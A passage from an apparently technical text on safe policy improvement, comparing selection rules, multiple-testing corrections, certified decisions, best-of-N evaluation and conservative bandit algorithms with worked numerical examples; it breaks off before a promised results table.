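Suppose a service has 12,500 records and puts 2,500 in the selection set and 10,000 in the test set. For each candidate, it estimates the gain τ̂ and the standard deviation σ̂ of the individual terms from the selection set. It then predicts the standard error in the test as

s = σ̂ / √(size of the test set).

For example, a standard deviation of 50 percentage points gives s = 0.5. The service has three candidates:

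| Candidate | Estimated gain τ̂ | Predicted standard error s | Predicted 95% lower bound | Estimated pass probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.6 | −0.63 | 35% |
| B | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 77% |
| C | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 95% |

The rule of choosing the candidate with the **highest estimated gain** selects A. It does not account for the coming test, which A would fail about two times in three even if its true gain were 2.0.

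**The 2015 rule of Thomas and colleagues.** This rule picks the candidate with the highest predicted value among those it expects to pass. If it expects none to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted lower bound. Thomas and colleagues compared each policy with a fixed floor, but in terms of gains the score is

τ̂ if τ̂ − zs ≥ 0, and τ̂ − zs otherwise.

At δ = 5%, B and C have positive predicted bounds, and the rule picks B because its estimate is higher. UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* describes nearly the same method, which looks for the best solution among those that would pass if the test data had the same mean and standard deviation as the selection data.

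**The product rule of Cho and colleagues.** Their single-candidate procedure, CSPI (calibrated safe policy improvement), picks the candidate with the highest value of

τ̂ × Φ(τ̂/s − z).

The rule uses the earlier formula for expected improvement, gain times pass probability, with estimates in place of the true values. At δ = 5%, the products are 0.69 for A, 0.93 for B and 0.48 for C, so the rule selects B.

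The 2015 rule is a cruder version of the product rule, which weighs a candidate's chance of passing continuously. A predicted lower bound is above zero exactly when the estimated pass probability is above 50%. The 2015 rule therefore treats a candidate with a 51% chance of passing as if it were certain to pass, and ranks one with a 49% chance below every candidate with a chance above 50%.

The next table gives each rule's choice at several tolerances, with the expected improvement in brackets if the estimates are exactly right.

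| δ | Highest estimate | 2015 rule | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | A (1.32) | A (1.32) | A (1.32) |
| 11% | A (1.02) | A (1.02) | B (1.06) |
| 5% | A (0.69) | B (0.93) | B (0.93) |
| 0.5% | A (0.18) | C (0.39) | B (0.52) |
| 0.1% | A (0.07) | C (0.30) | C (0.30) |

At δ = 0.5%, B has a 43% chance of passing, so the 2015 rule selects C instead. But B's gain is more than twice C's, which makes the risk worthwhile. At δ = 0.1%, the product rule also selects C, narrowly (0.298 to 0.294).

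The tolerance δ therefore determines which policy the service looks for, as well as whether that policy passes. The product rule switches from A to B when δ falls to about 12%, and from B to C at about 0.11%. If the service picks A for a 20% limit and then tests it at 0.1%, A has a 3% chance of passing, whereas C would have had a 60% chance. The service should therefore set δ before it chooses the candidate. A strict limit also lowers the gain from a successful test, from 2.0 points with A to 0.5 with C.

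In the experiments by Cho and colleagues with δ = 5%, CSPI passed the test more often than the 2015 procedure with a t-test, by a factor of more than two in two simulated populations and by about 50% in the French data. These figures don't isolate the effect of the selection rule, because CSPI also used the more precise doubly robust estimates, while the older procedure used importance weighting.

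### Why a lucky estimate counts twice

The products above are calculated as if the estimates were exact, but the estimates come from a selection set with a quarter as many records as the test set. B's standard error is 1.0 in the selection set and 0.5 in the test set. A's is 3.2 in the selection set, so its estimated gain of 2.0 is weak evidence of any gain.

The product rule uses the same estimate, τ̂, in both factors, so if chance raises τ̂, it raises both the apparent gain and the apparent pass probability. A candidate with no true gain and the same precision as B will have an estimate at least as high as B's 1.2 about 12% of the time. The rule will then give it a pass probability of at least 77% and a product of at least 0.93, although its real chance of passing is 5% and its real expected improvement is zero.

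The problem arises even without a search for the highest score. Over repeated selection sets, this candidate's estimated gain averages zero, but its estimated pass probability averages 23% and its product averages 0.27. The product is too high on average because positive estimates get a large weight and negative ones almost none. The error grows with the noise, so a candidate with no gain whose estimate was as precise as A's would have an average product of 0.87, nearly as high as B's 0.93.

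The 2015 rule has a similar weakness. In about one selection set in five, it would predict that a candidate with no gain will pass. Thomas and colleagues noticed that, when data were scarce, their search tended to find policies that seemed certain to pass and then failed. Cho and colleagues also describe the estimated pass probabilities as overly optimistic, and propose testing several candidates as a remedy. This optimism does not raise the rate of harmful adoptions above δ, because the test uses fresh data, but it does mean that some good candidates never reach the test.

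### Making the choice more cautious

A service with a record of past candidates can allow for luck directly, by averaging the product over the posterior distribution of each gain. If the posterior is normal with mean M and variance v, the result is

MΦ(k) + vφ(k) / √(s² + v), where k = (M − zs) / √(s² + v).

Suppose past gains followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point. At δ = 5%, A's score falls from 0.69 to 0.10, B's from 0.93 to 0.46, and C's only from 0.48 to 0.42, so B remains the choice. At δ = 20%, this assumption changes the choice from A to B, because most of A's apparent advantage was probably noise.

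Without such a record, the service can use a wider margin when it predicts the test result. UMass' *Coding Environment Setup* includes a function that does this, which makes the algorithm less likely to predict that a candidate will pass and more likely to choose a safer one. If the service doubled the margin in the 2015 rule, B's predicted bound at δ = 5% would fall to −0.44 and C's to 0.01. The rule would then pick C, which would halve the expected improvement if the original estimates were right, so the wider margin is worthwhile only when the selection data are really poor.

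Another approach is to split the selection data again. *Available Guardrails* (2026) does this for prediction systems that decline to answer when they are unsure. The method builds several candidates on one half of the data and compares them on the other half without further tuning, so a candidate that merely fits the quirks of the first half loses its advantage. It then refits the winner's scoring model on both halves before the final test.

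The same idea could correct the product rule. If the service estimated the gain on one half of the data and the pass probability on the other, chance would no longer raise both together, and the product for a candidate with no gain would average zero. But each estimate would be noisier, and picking the highest of many products would still favour candidates whose estimates were high by chance.

### Searching only near the baseline

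Thomas and colleagues proposed a remedy that limits the search itself. They consider only mixtures of a new policy π and the baseline,

απ(a|s) + (1 − α)π₀(a|s),

where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, an action that the baseline takes 40% of the time can end up with any probability from 20% to 70%. A small α leaves little room for the search to exploit errors in the data, but it also limits how good the best available policy can be.

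They choose α by cross-validation within the selection set:

1. Divide the selection data into up to 20 parts.
2. For a given α, leave out one part and use the others to find the mixture with the highest score under the 2015 rule.
3. Score that mixture on the part left out, and repeat until every part has had its turn.
4. Pick the α with the highest total score, then search again with that α on the whole selection set.

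A mixture that does well only by luck on the data used to find it will tend to score badly on the data left out. In the mountain-car problem, with the bound that holds at every sample size, cross-validation reduced the data needed for a safe improvement from 900 trajectories to 400. It helped mainly when data were scarce. In an incremental version of the algorithm, Thomas and colleagues dropped cross-validation after the first successful change, because it took much more computing time and later brought little improvement.

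When each person needs only one decision, mixing a fixed candidate with the baseline at α = 0.5 halves both its gain and the standard error of that gain. The ratio τ̂/s and the pass probability therefore stay the same, while the expected improvement falls by half. In this setting, the restriction helps only by making the search less prone to error.

Mixing also makes the estimates more precise when there is a sequence of decisions. In the earlier example, a counsellor tossed a coin at each of ten meetings, and a candidate that always prescribed the same action had importance weights as high as 1,024. With α = 0.5, the candidate would prescribe that action 75% of the time, and the largest weight would be 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58. The variance of the weights would fall from 1,023 to about 8.

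### Using the same records for both tasks

*The Cram Method for Efficient Simultaneous Learning and Evaluation* (Jia, Imai and Li, 2024) describes one of the newer methods that avoid a single fixed split. The method divides the data into batches and alternates between learning and testing. With five batches, a service would learn a policy from the first and estimate its gain over the baseline on the other four. It would then learn a new policy from the first two and estimate the change in value on the remaining three, and so on. Adding these estimates gives the estimated gain of the final policy, which the service learns from all five batches.

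The method has no data left to measure the last change to the policy, so it relies on the policy having almost settled by then. In simulations based on 77 data-generating processes, Jia and colleagues found that the method's standard error was more than 40% smaller than with sample splitting, about the same reduction as tripling the test set would give. It also produced better policies. If B's standard error fell by 40%, from 0.5 to 0.3, its chance of passing a 5% test would rise from 77% to 99%.

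*SNPL* (safe noisy policy learning) uses all the data both to choose candidates from a fixed list and to test them. It adds random noise to each candidate's lower bound and to the threshold, then shortlists the candidates whose noisy bounds clear the noisy threshold. The noise limits how much any one person's record can affect the shortlist, an idea from research on data privacy. Because the shortlist depends only weakly on chance features of the data, the service can test it on the same records at a slightly stricter error level. With the noise setting that Cho and colleagues used, a 10% limit becomes about 8.1%. The bounds must also cover every policy on the shortlist.

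They tried it on an experiment about text-message notifications, with 2,949 candidate policies and effects that were tiny compared with the noise. When they split the data, a policy that looked safe in one part often failed in the other. With 12,000 observations and bounds valid at every sample size, their method adopted a new policy in 99% of runs, compared with 34% for the best alternative. In the simulation with 2,500 policies, where the effects were easier to detect, their method adopted one in only 20% of runs, while sample splitting that used a quarter of the data for selection adopted one in 51%.

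## Testing several candidates without raising the error rate

Testing several candidates on the same data gives a service more chances to find an improvement, but each test has to be stricter to keep the error rate within δ.

### What an extra candidate costs

If k candidates are all just below the baseline and their estimates are independent, the chance that at least one passes a test at level δ is 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ. With δ = 5%, this is 64% for 20 candidates, as in the previous section, and over 99% for 100.

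With k candidates, the Bonferroni correction tests each one at level δ/k, just as the earlier method divided δ among several outcomes. With ten candidates and δ = 5%, each test has a level of 0.5%, and the critical value (the number of standard errors by which an estimate must exceed zero) rises from 1.645 to 2.58. With a hundred candidates, it rises to 3.29.

Bonferroni works however the estimates are related, but it is stricter than necessary when candidates are similar. Age cutoffs of 36 and 37 treat almost the same people, so a sample that flatters one also flatters the other. Cho and colleagues allow for this with simultaneous lower bounds, which they calculate by simulation:

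1. Estimate each candidate's gain and standard error, and the correlations between the estimates.
2. Draw 10,000 sets of normal errors with mean zero and the same correlations.
3. In each set, record the largest error, measured in standard errors.
4. Find the critical value c that this largest error exceeds in only a share δ of the sets.
5. Give each candidate a lower bound equal to its estimated gain minus c times its standard error.

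In large samples, all these bounds lie below the true gains at the same time with probability at least 1 − δ. When they do, no harmful candidate passes, so the service can adopt any passing candidate without exceeding the limit.

The table shows how correlation affects the test for ten candidates at δ = 5%, assuming every pair of estimates has the same correlation. The last column gives the probability that candidate B from the previous section, with a true gain of 1.2 points and a standard error of 0.5, passes when the service tests it alongside nine others.

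| Correlation | Chance of at least one error without a correction | Critical value with the correction | B's pass probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 2.57 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 2.45 | 48% |
| 0.9 | 12% | 2.08 | 63% |
| 0.99 | 7% | 1.79 | 73% |
| 1 | 5% | 1.645 | 77% |

Testing nine near-copies of B alongside it lowers B's probability of passing by only 4 or 5 percentage points, while testing nine unrelated candidates lowers it by 34 points. With a hundred candidates, the critical value is 1.89 if their estimates have a correlation of 0.99, compared with 3.28 if they are independent.

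Age cutoffs fall between these extremes. If outcomes vary equally at all ages, the estimated gains of a cutoff that moves a share p of clients and one that moves a larger share q have a correlation of √(p/q). Testing ten cutoffs that move 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of clients requires a critical value of 2.27, which is between the values for four independent candidates (2.23) and five (2.32).

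Including similar candidates requires only a slightly stricter test, partly because they add little. If one fails, its neighbours will probably fail too. Testing several helps more when they differ and the service cannot tell from the selection data which is best. In an earlier example, one candidate had a true gain of three standard errors and nine had none, and the best split of the data gave the service a 48% chance of adopting the good one. If the service instead tests all ten on the full data and adopts the highest estimate among those that pass, the chance is 66%. With two candidates, the chance is 85%, compared with 71% for the best split.

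Testing every candidate on the full data requires a list of candidates that does not depend on those data. If an algorithm built the candidates from the same records, the bounds would have to cover every policy it might have built. Otherwise, the service still needs to split the data, using one part to build the candidates and the other to test them.

### CSPI-MT: several candidates in one test

CSPI-MT, where MT stands for multiple testing, keeps the split but can send more than one candidate to the test. Cho and colleagues argue that any choice of a single candidate from a small selection set is unstable. Their algorithm uses the selection set for the first four steps:

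1. Start with the candidate that has the highest estimated pass probability.
2. Consider only candidates whose estimated gain is at least as high as the starting candidate's.
3. Sort these by how strongly their estimates correlate with the starting candidate's, strongest first.
4. Add each one provisionally, recalculate the joint critical value, and predict the lower bounds in the test. Keep the addition only if every predicted bound is above zero.
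5. On the test set, calculate simultaneous lower bounds for all the candidates kept.
6. If no bound is above zero, keep the baseline. Otherwise, re-estimate the gains of the passing candidates on the entire data set and adopt the one with the highest estimate.

The algorithm starts with the candidate that has the largest estimated gain relative to its standard error, whereas the product rule would start with the one that has the highest expected improvement. Larger gains come from candidates added later. Because the algorithm sorts candidates by correlation, it first tries those that raise the critical value least. In step 4, as Cho and colleagues describe it in their text, the search stops at the first candidate that would push a bound below zero, but in their pseudocode it skips that candidate and tries the next.

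With 20 candidates, adding them one at a time requires at most 19 checks. Checking every possible set would take too long, because there are over a million. Step 6 can safely reuse the selection data because the limit on harm holds whichever passing candidate the service adopts.

The previous section's three candidates had estimated gains of 2.0 for A, 1.2 for B and 0.5 for C, with predicted standard errors of 1.6, 0.5 and 0.15. If their errors are independent, the algorithm starts with C, which has a 95% probability of passing. Adding B raises the critical value to 1.95 and gives predicted bounds of 0.21 for C and 0.22 for B, so the algorithm keeps B. Adding A would raise the critical value to 2.12 and give A a predicted bound of −1.39, so the algorithm leaves A out.

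If the estimates are exactly right, B passes this joint test 67% of the time and C passes 92%. The service adopts B whenever B passes. When B fails, C usually passes, and the service adopts C instead. It therefore makes a change in 97% of samples, with an expected improvement of 0.96 points, compared with 77% and 0.93 points when it tested B alone.

Very noisy selection data can prevent the algorithm from adding candidates. If even the starting candidate has a predicted bound below zero, no addition can satisfy step 4, and the service tests only the starting candidate. That candidate is the one most likely to pass, even if its gain is small.

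Testing the candidates in a fixed order avoids the correction. The service could test C at the full 5% level, test B only if C passes, and adopt the last candidate that passes. It can then adopt a harmful candidate only if the first harmful one in the order passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. In the example, this raises the expected improvement to 0.99, and the service replaces the baseline in 95% of samples. But if the first candidate fails, the service must keep the baseline, however good the others are.

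### Choosing the highest lower bound

*Policy Learning with Confidence* (Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues, 2025; revised October 2026) proposes a rule that doesn't require splitting the data when the list of policies is fixed in advance. The rule calculates simultaneous lower bounds for all the policies, chooses the policy with the highest bound, and reports that bound as a guarantee. Because the bounds hold for every policy at once, they also hold for the chosen one, with no further correction for the winner's curse.

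The rule belongs to a family that chooses the policy with the highest value of

V̂(π) − k × s(π),

where V̂ is the estimated value, s is its standard error and k is a penalty for imprecision. With k = 0 this is empirical welfare maximisation. Chernozhukov and colleagues set k equal to the joint critical value.

Applying the rule to gains over a baseline makes the safety test part of the choice. The baseline's own bound is zero, so the rule keeps the baseline unless some candidate has a positive bound.

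The penalty can be shown on a graph that plots each policy's standard error on the horizontal axis and its estimated value on the vertical axis. The upper edge of the points forms a frontier of policies for which no other policy has both a higher estimate and a lower standard error. The rule chooses the last point that a line with slope k touches as it moves upwards. At that position, the line meets the vertical axis at the guaranteed value. Chernozhukov and colleagues compare this with Harry Markowitz's 1952 theory of investment portfolios, except that the risk here is imprecision in the estimate rather than variation in the returns.

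If we now treat the figures for A, B and C as full-sample estimates of their gains, the choice depends on k as follows:

| Penalty k | Choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.73 | A |
| 0.73 to 2.00 | B |
| 2.00 to 3.33 | C |
| Above 3.33 | Baseline |

With independent errors and δ = 5%, the critical value is 2.12. C has the highest bound, 0.18, followed by B with 0.14 and A with −1.39. The rule therefore chooses C, although B has the highest expected improvement. With δ = 10%, the critical value would be 1.82 and the rule would choose B.

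B and C both pass at δ = 5%, so the service can adopt either one within its limit on harm. If it has to promise a minimum improvement, for instance to a funder, C is the better choice because 0.18 points is the largest gain the service can guarantee. If it only has to avoid harm, it can use the bounds to rule out unsafe candidates and then adopt the remaining candidate with the highest estimate, which is B.

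If the three estimates are the true gains and the service repeats the whole procedure on new samples, choosing the highest bound yields an average gain of 0.97 points, while choosing the highest estimate among the candidates that pass yields 1.11. Part of this advantage comes from A, which passes in 19% of samples. When A passes, its estimate is always above 3.39, although its true gain is 2.0, so the service should report the lower bound rather than the estimate.

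### Whether the penalty reduces regret

Chernozhukov and colleagues also derive an upper limit on regret for any penalty k. When the estimates are normally distributed, the following holds with probability at least 1 − 2β:

regret ≤ s₀ × (q₀ + k) + s_max × max(q − k, 0).

Here s₀ is the smallest standard error among the truly best policies, and s_max is the largest on the whole list. Both q and q₀ are critical values for error level β, but q covers the whole list and q₀ covers only the truly best policies.

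With no penalty, the limit on regret depends on the least precise estimate on the list, even if that estimate is for a poor policy. With k = q, the second term disappears and the limit depends only on the precision of the best policy's estimate. If B is really the best of the three candidates and β = 5%, the limit is 4.2 points without a penalty and 1.9 points with k = 2.12.

If A is really the best, however, the limit is 6.0 points either way. A lower limit on regret doesn't guarantee lower average regret. In the simulations by Berman and colleagues described earlier, uncorrected estimates had the lowest regret whenever the treatments differed. The result therefore supports a penalty mainly when the list contains imprecise estimates of policies that are unlikely to be the best.

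### Dividing a public budget

Chernozhukov and colleagues applied their rule to 14 American social programmes with estimates from randomised trials. They measured the value of each programme by its benefit to recipients per dollar of net cost to the government. A government can divide its budget among programmes, so the candidate policies include every possible division. They used δ = 5% and analysed programmes for people over 25 separately from those for younger people.

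| | Highest estimate | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| **Over 25: allocation** | All to "wrap-around" employment services | 97% to Medicaid for single adults, 3% to job training |
| Estimated benefit per dollar | 1.39 | 1.17 |
| Lower bound | −2.14 | 1.04 |
| **25 and under: allocation** | All to Head Start, a preschool programme | 51% to Head Start, 49% to college grants in Wisconsin |
| Estimated benefit per dollar | 1.84 | 1.64 |
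| Lower bound | 0.48 | 0.76 |

For older people, the wrap-around services had a standard error of 1.11, compared with 0.04 for Medicaid. Choosing Medicaid lowered the estimated benefit per dollar by 0.22 but raised the guaranteed benefit by more than 3. For younger people, Head Start and the college grants both had large standard errors. Their estimates came from separate studies, so the errors were independent, and splitting the budget between the two programs reduced the standard error from 0.47 to about 0.30.

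Allowing the budget to be divided among programmes requires a larger critical value. For the eight programmes for older people, it was about 3.2, because the bounds had to cover every possible division. Choosing a single programme would have required only 2.49. The critical value stays finite even though there are infinitely many divisions, because all their errors come from the same eight estimates.

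These guarantees cover only sampling error. Chernozhukov and colleagues inferred the standard errors from published intervals and did not account for other choices in the original studies, such as how to forecast lifetime earnings. The guarantees also apply to an allocation's value, not its gain over the current budget. A government deciding whether to change its spending would need bounds on the difference between the proposed allocation and the current one.

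### Certified decisions

Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, treat rules like this one as part of a general theory. A certified decision pairs a recommendation with a certificate, their term for an upper bound on the recommendation's loss that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If the problem is stated in terms of value instead of loss, the certificate is a lower bound on value.

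To make a certified decision, the analyst first builds a confidence set that contains the true state of the world with probability at least 1 − δ. For each action, the analyst finds the worst result in the set, then recommends the action whose worst result is best and reports that result as the certificate. Choosing the candidate with the highest simultaneous lower bound is one example of this method.

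Andrews and Chen prove that no other method of producing certificates does better than this recipe. Any certified decision defines a confidence set, which consists of all the states in which its certificate would be correct. Applying the recipe to that set gives a certificate that is at least as good, up to an arbitrarily small margin needed when no exact best action exists.

A service that cares only about the guarantee should therefore choose the candidate with the highest simultaneous lower bound, rather than the one with the highest estimate. In the example, among the candidates that pass, choosing by estimate gives B with a guarantee of 0.14, while the recipe gives C with 0.18. Choosing B still gives the higher average gain.

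With one candidate and a normally distributed estimate, the best certified decision is the ordinary safety test. The service adopts the candidate if its lower bound is positive, and that bound is the certificate. Otherwise, the service keeps the baseline and the certificate is zero.

The answer changes if the certificate concerns regret instead of value. With an ordinary two-sided confidence interval, the recipe then selects the candidate whenever its estimate is positive, at any confidence level. For example, it would select the move from private to public counselling, which the safety test rejected, with a 95% certificate that regret is at most 0.66 points. The safety test differs because it counts only losses relative to the baseline as harm.

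Certificates are also useful to someone who cannot check the analysis. Suppose a minister knows that 24.8% of job seekers find work under the current programme, and accepts a recommendation only if its certificate guarantees at least that rate. The certificate is wrong at most 5% of the time, and the worst possible programme, in which nobody found work, would lower the rate by 24.8 points. Following this rule can therefore lower the average rate by at most 0.05 × 24.8 = 1.24 points, however poor the recommendations are.

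Andrews and Chen applied several methods to the choice of a language model, using ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. The methods usually all recommended the same model, but they disagreed when Andrews and Chen subtracted a penalty for price from the ratings and considered only non-proprietary models. GLM 5.3 then had the highest adjusted rating but a much larger standard error than the runner-up, Mimo 2.5. Choosing the highest bound led to Mimo 2.5, with a better guarantee than any method could give for GLM 5.3.

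Their results also show that simultaneous bounds weaken when the list of candidates is long. Correcting only for plausible winners almost always gave better guarantees than using bounds that covered every model. Allowing every mixture of the 394 models lowered the guarantee by about 10 rating points, although mixing had helped with a handful of social programmes. For a list of n models, the critical value grows roughly with √(ln n) if the user must choose one, but with √n if the user can mix them.

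Andrews and Chen did not have the correlations between the ratings, so they treated the errors as independent. They note that a Bonferroni correction would remain valid without this assumption.

### How many answers a language model should generate

Best-of-N sampling, in which a scoring model picks one of a language model's N answers, also involves several candidates, since each N above the baseline of 1 is a separate policy. A larger N always raises the expected score but can lower true quality, because the top-scoring answers are increasingly ones the scoring model overrates. The user therefore needs data on true quality to choose N.

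The rule in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* needs one answer of known quality for each past prompt. It estimates the gain from each N with importance weights, corrected by predictions. If an answer scores higher than a share F of the model's other answers to the same prompt, its weight is approximately

N × Fᴺ⁻¹.

With N = 8, an answer in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.06 and one at the top has a weight of 8. With N = 256, an answer that beats 99% of the others has a weight of about 20, while one that beats 95% has a weight close to zero.

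The rule then calculates simultaneous lower bounds on the gains for every N above 1. It chooses the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is positive. The estimates all use the same past answers, so they are correlated and the correction for multiple comparisons is smaller than Bonferroni's.

In one experiment, Qwen3.5-4B answered school mathematics questions, and a fairly weak scoring model picked one of N answers to each question. N = 1 was the best choice. Picking the N with the highest estimated value did worse than N = 1 in 73% of repetitions, with an average loss of 0.82 percentage points in accuracy. The rule with lower bounds reduced these figures to 14% and 0.19 points.

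The 14% harm rate is well above the intended 5%. The guarantee holds only in large samples. The experiment had 3,973 prompts, but at N = 256 the uneven weights made them equivalent to only about 25. If the few answers with large weights all happen to be correct, the bound is too high. At N = 256, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 85% of the time. Allowing values up to N = 512, where the data were equivalent to about ten prompts, raised the harm rate to 33%.

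Importance weighting without the predictions was safer, with a harm rate of 1%, but it achieved less of the possible gain when a larger N was useful. With Gemma-2-2B and a better scoring model, the largest possible gain was 23.7 points, of which the rule obtained 20.6 with the predictions and 16.2 without them. A user who wants to keep the predictions can reduce the risk by leaving out values of N for which only a few records are usable, which also lowers the critical value for the rest.

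## Trying and updating policies in use

The tests so far use existing data. If a service gathers new data by trying a candidate policy on its clients, the trial can harm them even if the service later rejects the policy. The service therefore also has to limit which policies it tries and how many people it tries them on.

### Expected improvement with a constraint

Bayesian optimisation scores each untried setting by its expected improvement, as described earlier. When a second outcome must stay within a limit, the usual score is

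expected improvement × probability that the constraint holds.

If the two outcomes are modelled as independent, this product is the average improvement when any setting that breaks the limit counts as zero.

In the earlier example, two candidates had expected improvements of 0.763 and 0.542. Suppose clients' dropout rate must not exceed 8%, and the candidates have a 40% and a 90% chance of meeting that limit. Multiplying each expected improvement by that chance gives scores of 0.305 and 0.488, so the search tries the second candidate first. But a third candidate with an expected improvement of 6 and a 10% chance of meeting the limit would score 0.6, so the search would try it first even though it would probably break the limit.

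The product therefore avoids trials that would probably be wasted, but it doesn't protect trial participants. That is acceptable in a simulator or a laboratory, where a bad trial loses only time. Michael Gelbart and colleagues proposed in 2014 that the final choice should satisfy the constraint with at least a stated probability, because noisy measurements can't establish for certain that it does.

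### Trying only settings already shown to be safe

SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, applies the limit to every trial. As *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) sets out, the user needs at least one setting known to be safe, a minimum acceptable outcome h, and a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the outcome can change between settings. A new setting x′ counts as safe if some safe setting x satisfies

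lower bound at x − L × distance from x to x′ ≥ h.

Suppose advisers have 40 clients each and the service wants to know whether they could take more. The re-employment rate must be at least 24%. Its lower bound at 40 clients is 26%, and each extra client lowers the rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, so any caseload up to 50 is safe to try. If a trial at 50 gives a lower bound of 25%, the safe range extends to 55.

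At each step, the algorithm considers the safe settings that could still be the best and those where a good result would enlarge the safe range. It tries the one with the most uncertain outcome.

Because of this caution, SafeOpt would never reach a caseload of 100 if caseloads from 60 to 80 were unsafe, even if 100 worked well with a different way of organising meetings. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which extends the method to several constraints for tuning robots, therefore compares its results with the best setting that a safe search could reach from the same start. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out that SafeOpt also uses trials to enlarge the safe range in directions already known to be poor, and proposes enlarging it only towards settings that could still be the best.

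The safety of the trials also depends on L, which users rarely know. If each extra client could really lower re-employment by 0.5 points, the rate at 50 clients could be as low as 21%. Some popular variants leave out L and rely on the statistical model's confidence bounds, so their safety depends on how accurate that model is.

### When nobody observes the baseline's outcome

SafeOpt learns from measurements of the constraint. If the constraint is that a patient must do about as well as under standard care, no measurement is possible, because a patient who receives the new treatment doesn't also receive the old one. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, replace the missing outcome with a cautious prediction:

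1. Train a model on some of the records from standard care to predict its outcome.
2. On the remaining records, measure how far actual outcomes exceed the predictions.
3. For each new patient, add a high quantile of those errors to the prediction. With the 99% quantile, the result is an upper bound that the standard-care outcome exceeds at most 1% of the time.
4. Record a violation if the new treatment's outcome falls short of this bound by more than a tolerance ω.
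5. Widen the confidence intervals that define the safe range when violations become too frequent, and narrow them when violations are rare.

Suppose the model predicts that standard care would lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 points, and the 99% quantile of the errors is 5, so the upper bound is 15. If the new drug lowers blood pressure by 12 points, it falls 3 points short of that bound. With a tolerance of 2, the trial counts as a violation, although the drug probably did better than standard care. The trial would not count as a violation if the tolerance were 4.

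The user sets a limit on the share of trials that are violations. Part of that limit has to cover errors in the upper bound, so a 10% limit with a 1% error rate leaves (0.10 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01) = 9.1% for violations the method can detect. The method also reserves room for violations that happen before it can adjust. With 100 trials, the settings in the experiments, and an initial error term of zero, the formula gives a working target of about 3%.

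Avery and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reaction, film recommendations and synthetic data, running each experiment ten times. The method's rate of recorded violations stayed below the 10% limit, and only a few of those violations were real. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation had violation rates far above 10%. A larger tolerance led to better results and fewer returns to the baseline.

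The limit applies to individual trials, so up to ten patients in a hundred could do worse than the tolerance allows, with no bound on how much worse. Avery and colleagues warn that controlling this rate alone is not enough for most medical uses. Comparing a treatment with several baselines also uses up the limit quickly. Under a 5% limit, four predictions with a 1% error rate each leave only about 1% for other violations.

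### Conservative bandits

A service may be able to tolerate a bad trial if its total performance stays high enough. In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among several options and sees the reward only from the option chosen. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, add the requirement that the total expected reward never fall below a fraction 1 − α of what the baseline would have earned:

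μ(I₁) + … + μ(Iₜ) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t at every time t.

Here Iₛ is the option chosen in round s, μ(Iₛ) is its true average reward and μ₀ is the baseline's. The difference between the two sides is the budget. If the baseline returns 25% of clients to work and α is 10%, each client in the baseline programme adds 0.025 jobs to the budget. An unknown option might have a success rate of zero, so trying it once could use 0.225. Nine clients in the baseline programme therefore add enough to the budget for one trial.

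Their algorithm, Conservative UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), repeats these steps:

1. Compute upper and lower confidence bounds on each option's average reward.
2. Find the option with the highest upper bound, which is the one that could be best.
3. Add up the lower bounds for all past choices and this one, then subtract (1 − α)μ₀t.
4. If the result is at least zero, use the option. Otherwise, use the baseline and let the budget grow.

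With probability at least 1 − δ, the constraint holds in every round and the regret after n rounds with K alternatives is at most of order

√(nKL) + KL / (αμ₀),

where L grows only logarithmically with n. The first term is the regret of an ordinary algorithm, and the second is the price of the constraint. Halving α doubles the second term. A hundred times as many rounds raises the first term about tenfold but hardly changes the second, so the constraint matters less over time.

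A simpler approach would use only the baseline until the budget could cover everything an ordinary algorithm might lose. Its worst-case regret is about 1/(αμ₀) times that of an ordinary algorithm, or 20 times if α is 0.1 and μ₀ is 0.5. Wu and colleagues also prove that any algorithm satisfying the constraint has worst-case regret of at least order K/(αμ₀), even if the constraint applies only at the end. The extra term in their own algorithm's regret is therefore close to the minimum.

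The bound is not very informative for short trials. In one simulation, the baseline had an average reward of 0.5, one alternative had 0.6 and three had 0.4. The explicit bound falls below the regret of always using the baseline only after about 300,000 rounds, with α = 10%, δ = 5% and the simpler of Wu and colleagues' two confidence formulas. The algorithm's actual regret was much lower than the bound, and it eventually performed nearly as well as an algorithm without the constraint.

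The constraint allows a margin below the baseline, so small losses can continue indefinitely. If the baseline's success rate is 25% and α is 10%, a programme with a 24% success rate would never violate the constraint. The algorithm would eventually abandon that programme if a better one were available, because it is also designed to minimise regret.

Several later papers change what the constraint covers:

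- *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) allows a baseline that chooses different actions in different rounds, as a company's existing strategy would.
- *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to rewards actually received, so bad luck also counts.
- *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considers sequences of decisions, where returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget at once. A counsellor who goes back to the old policy still has clients in the situations that the new one created.

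### Counting the baseline's uncertainty once

The algorithm can also estimate an unknown μ₀, but the usual method compares the lower bound for an option with the upper bound for the baseline. Suppose an option is identical to the baseline and both have a success rate between 20% and 30%. With α = 10%, the option adds a tenth of its success rate to the budget, which is at least 2 points. The separate bounds instead give 20 − 0.9 × 30 = −7 points, so the option appears to reduce the budget.

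In *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, Cheng (2026) removes this penalty by bounding the difference directly, for the same reason that a safety test should estimate the gain rather than two separate values. Cheng also recalculates the bound on all past decisions as new data arrive. Otherwise, a decision that looked risky when the service made it would still count against the budget after later data had shown it to be harmless.

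Cheng simulated 200 rounds with 32 options in each and required the total reward to stay above 95% of the baseline's. The algorithm started with 20 observations, either of varied options or only of the baseline. The table shows how often each method fell back on the baseline and how much more it earned than the baseline, averaged over 256 runs.

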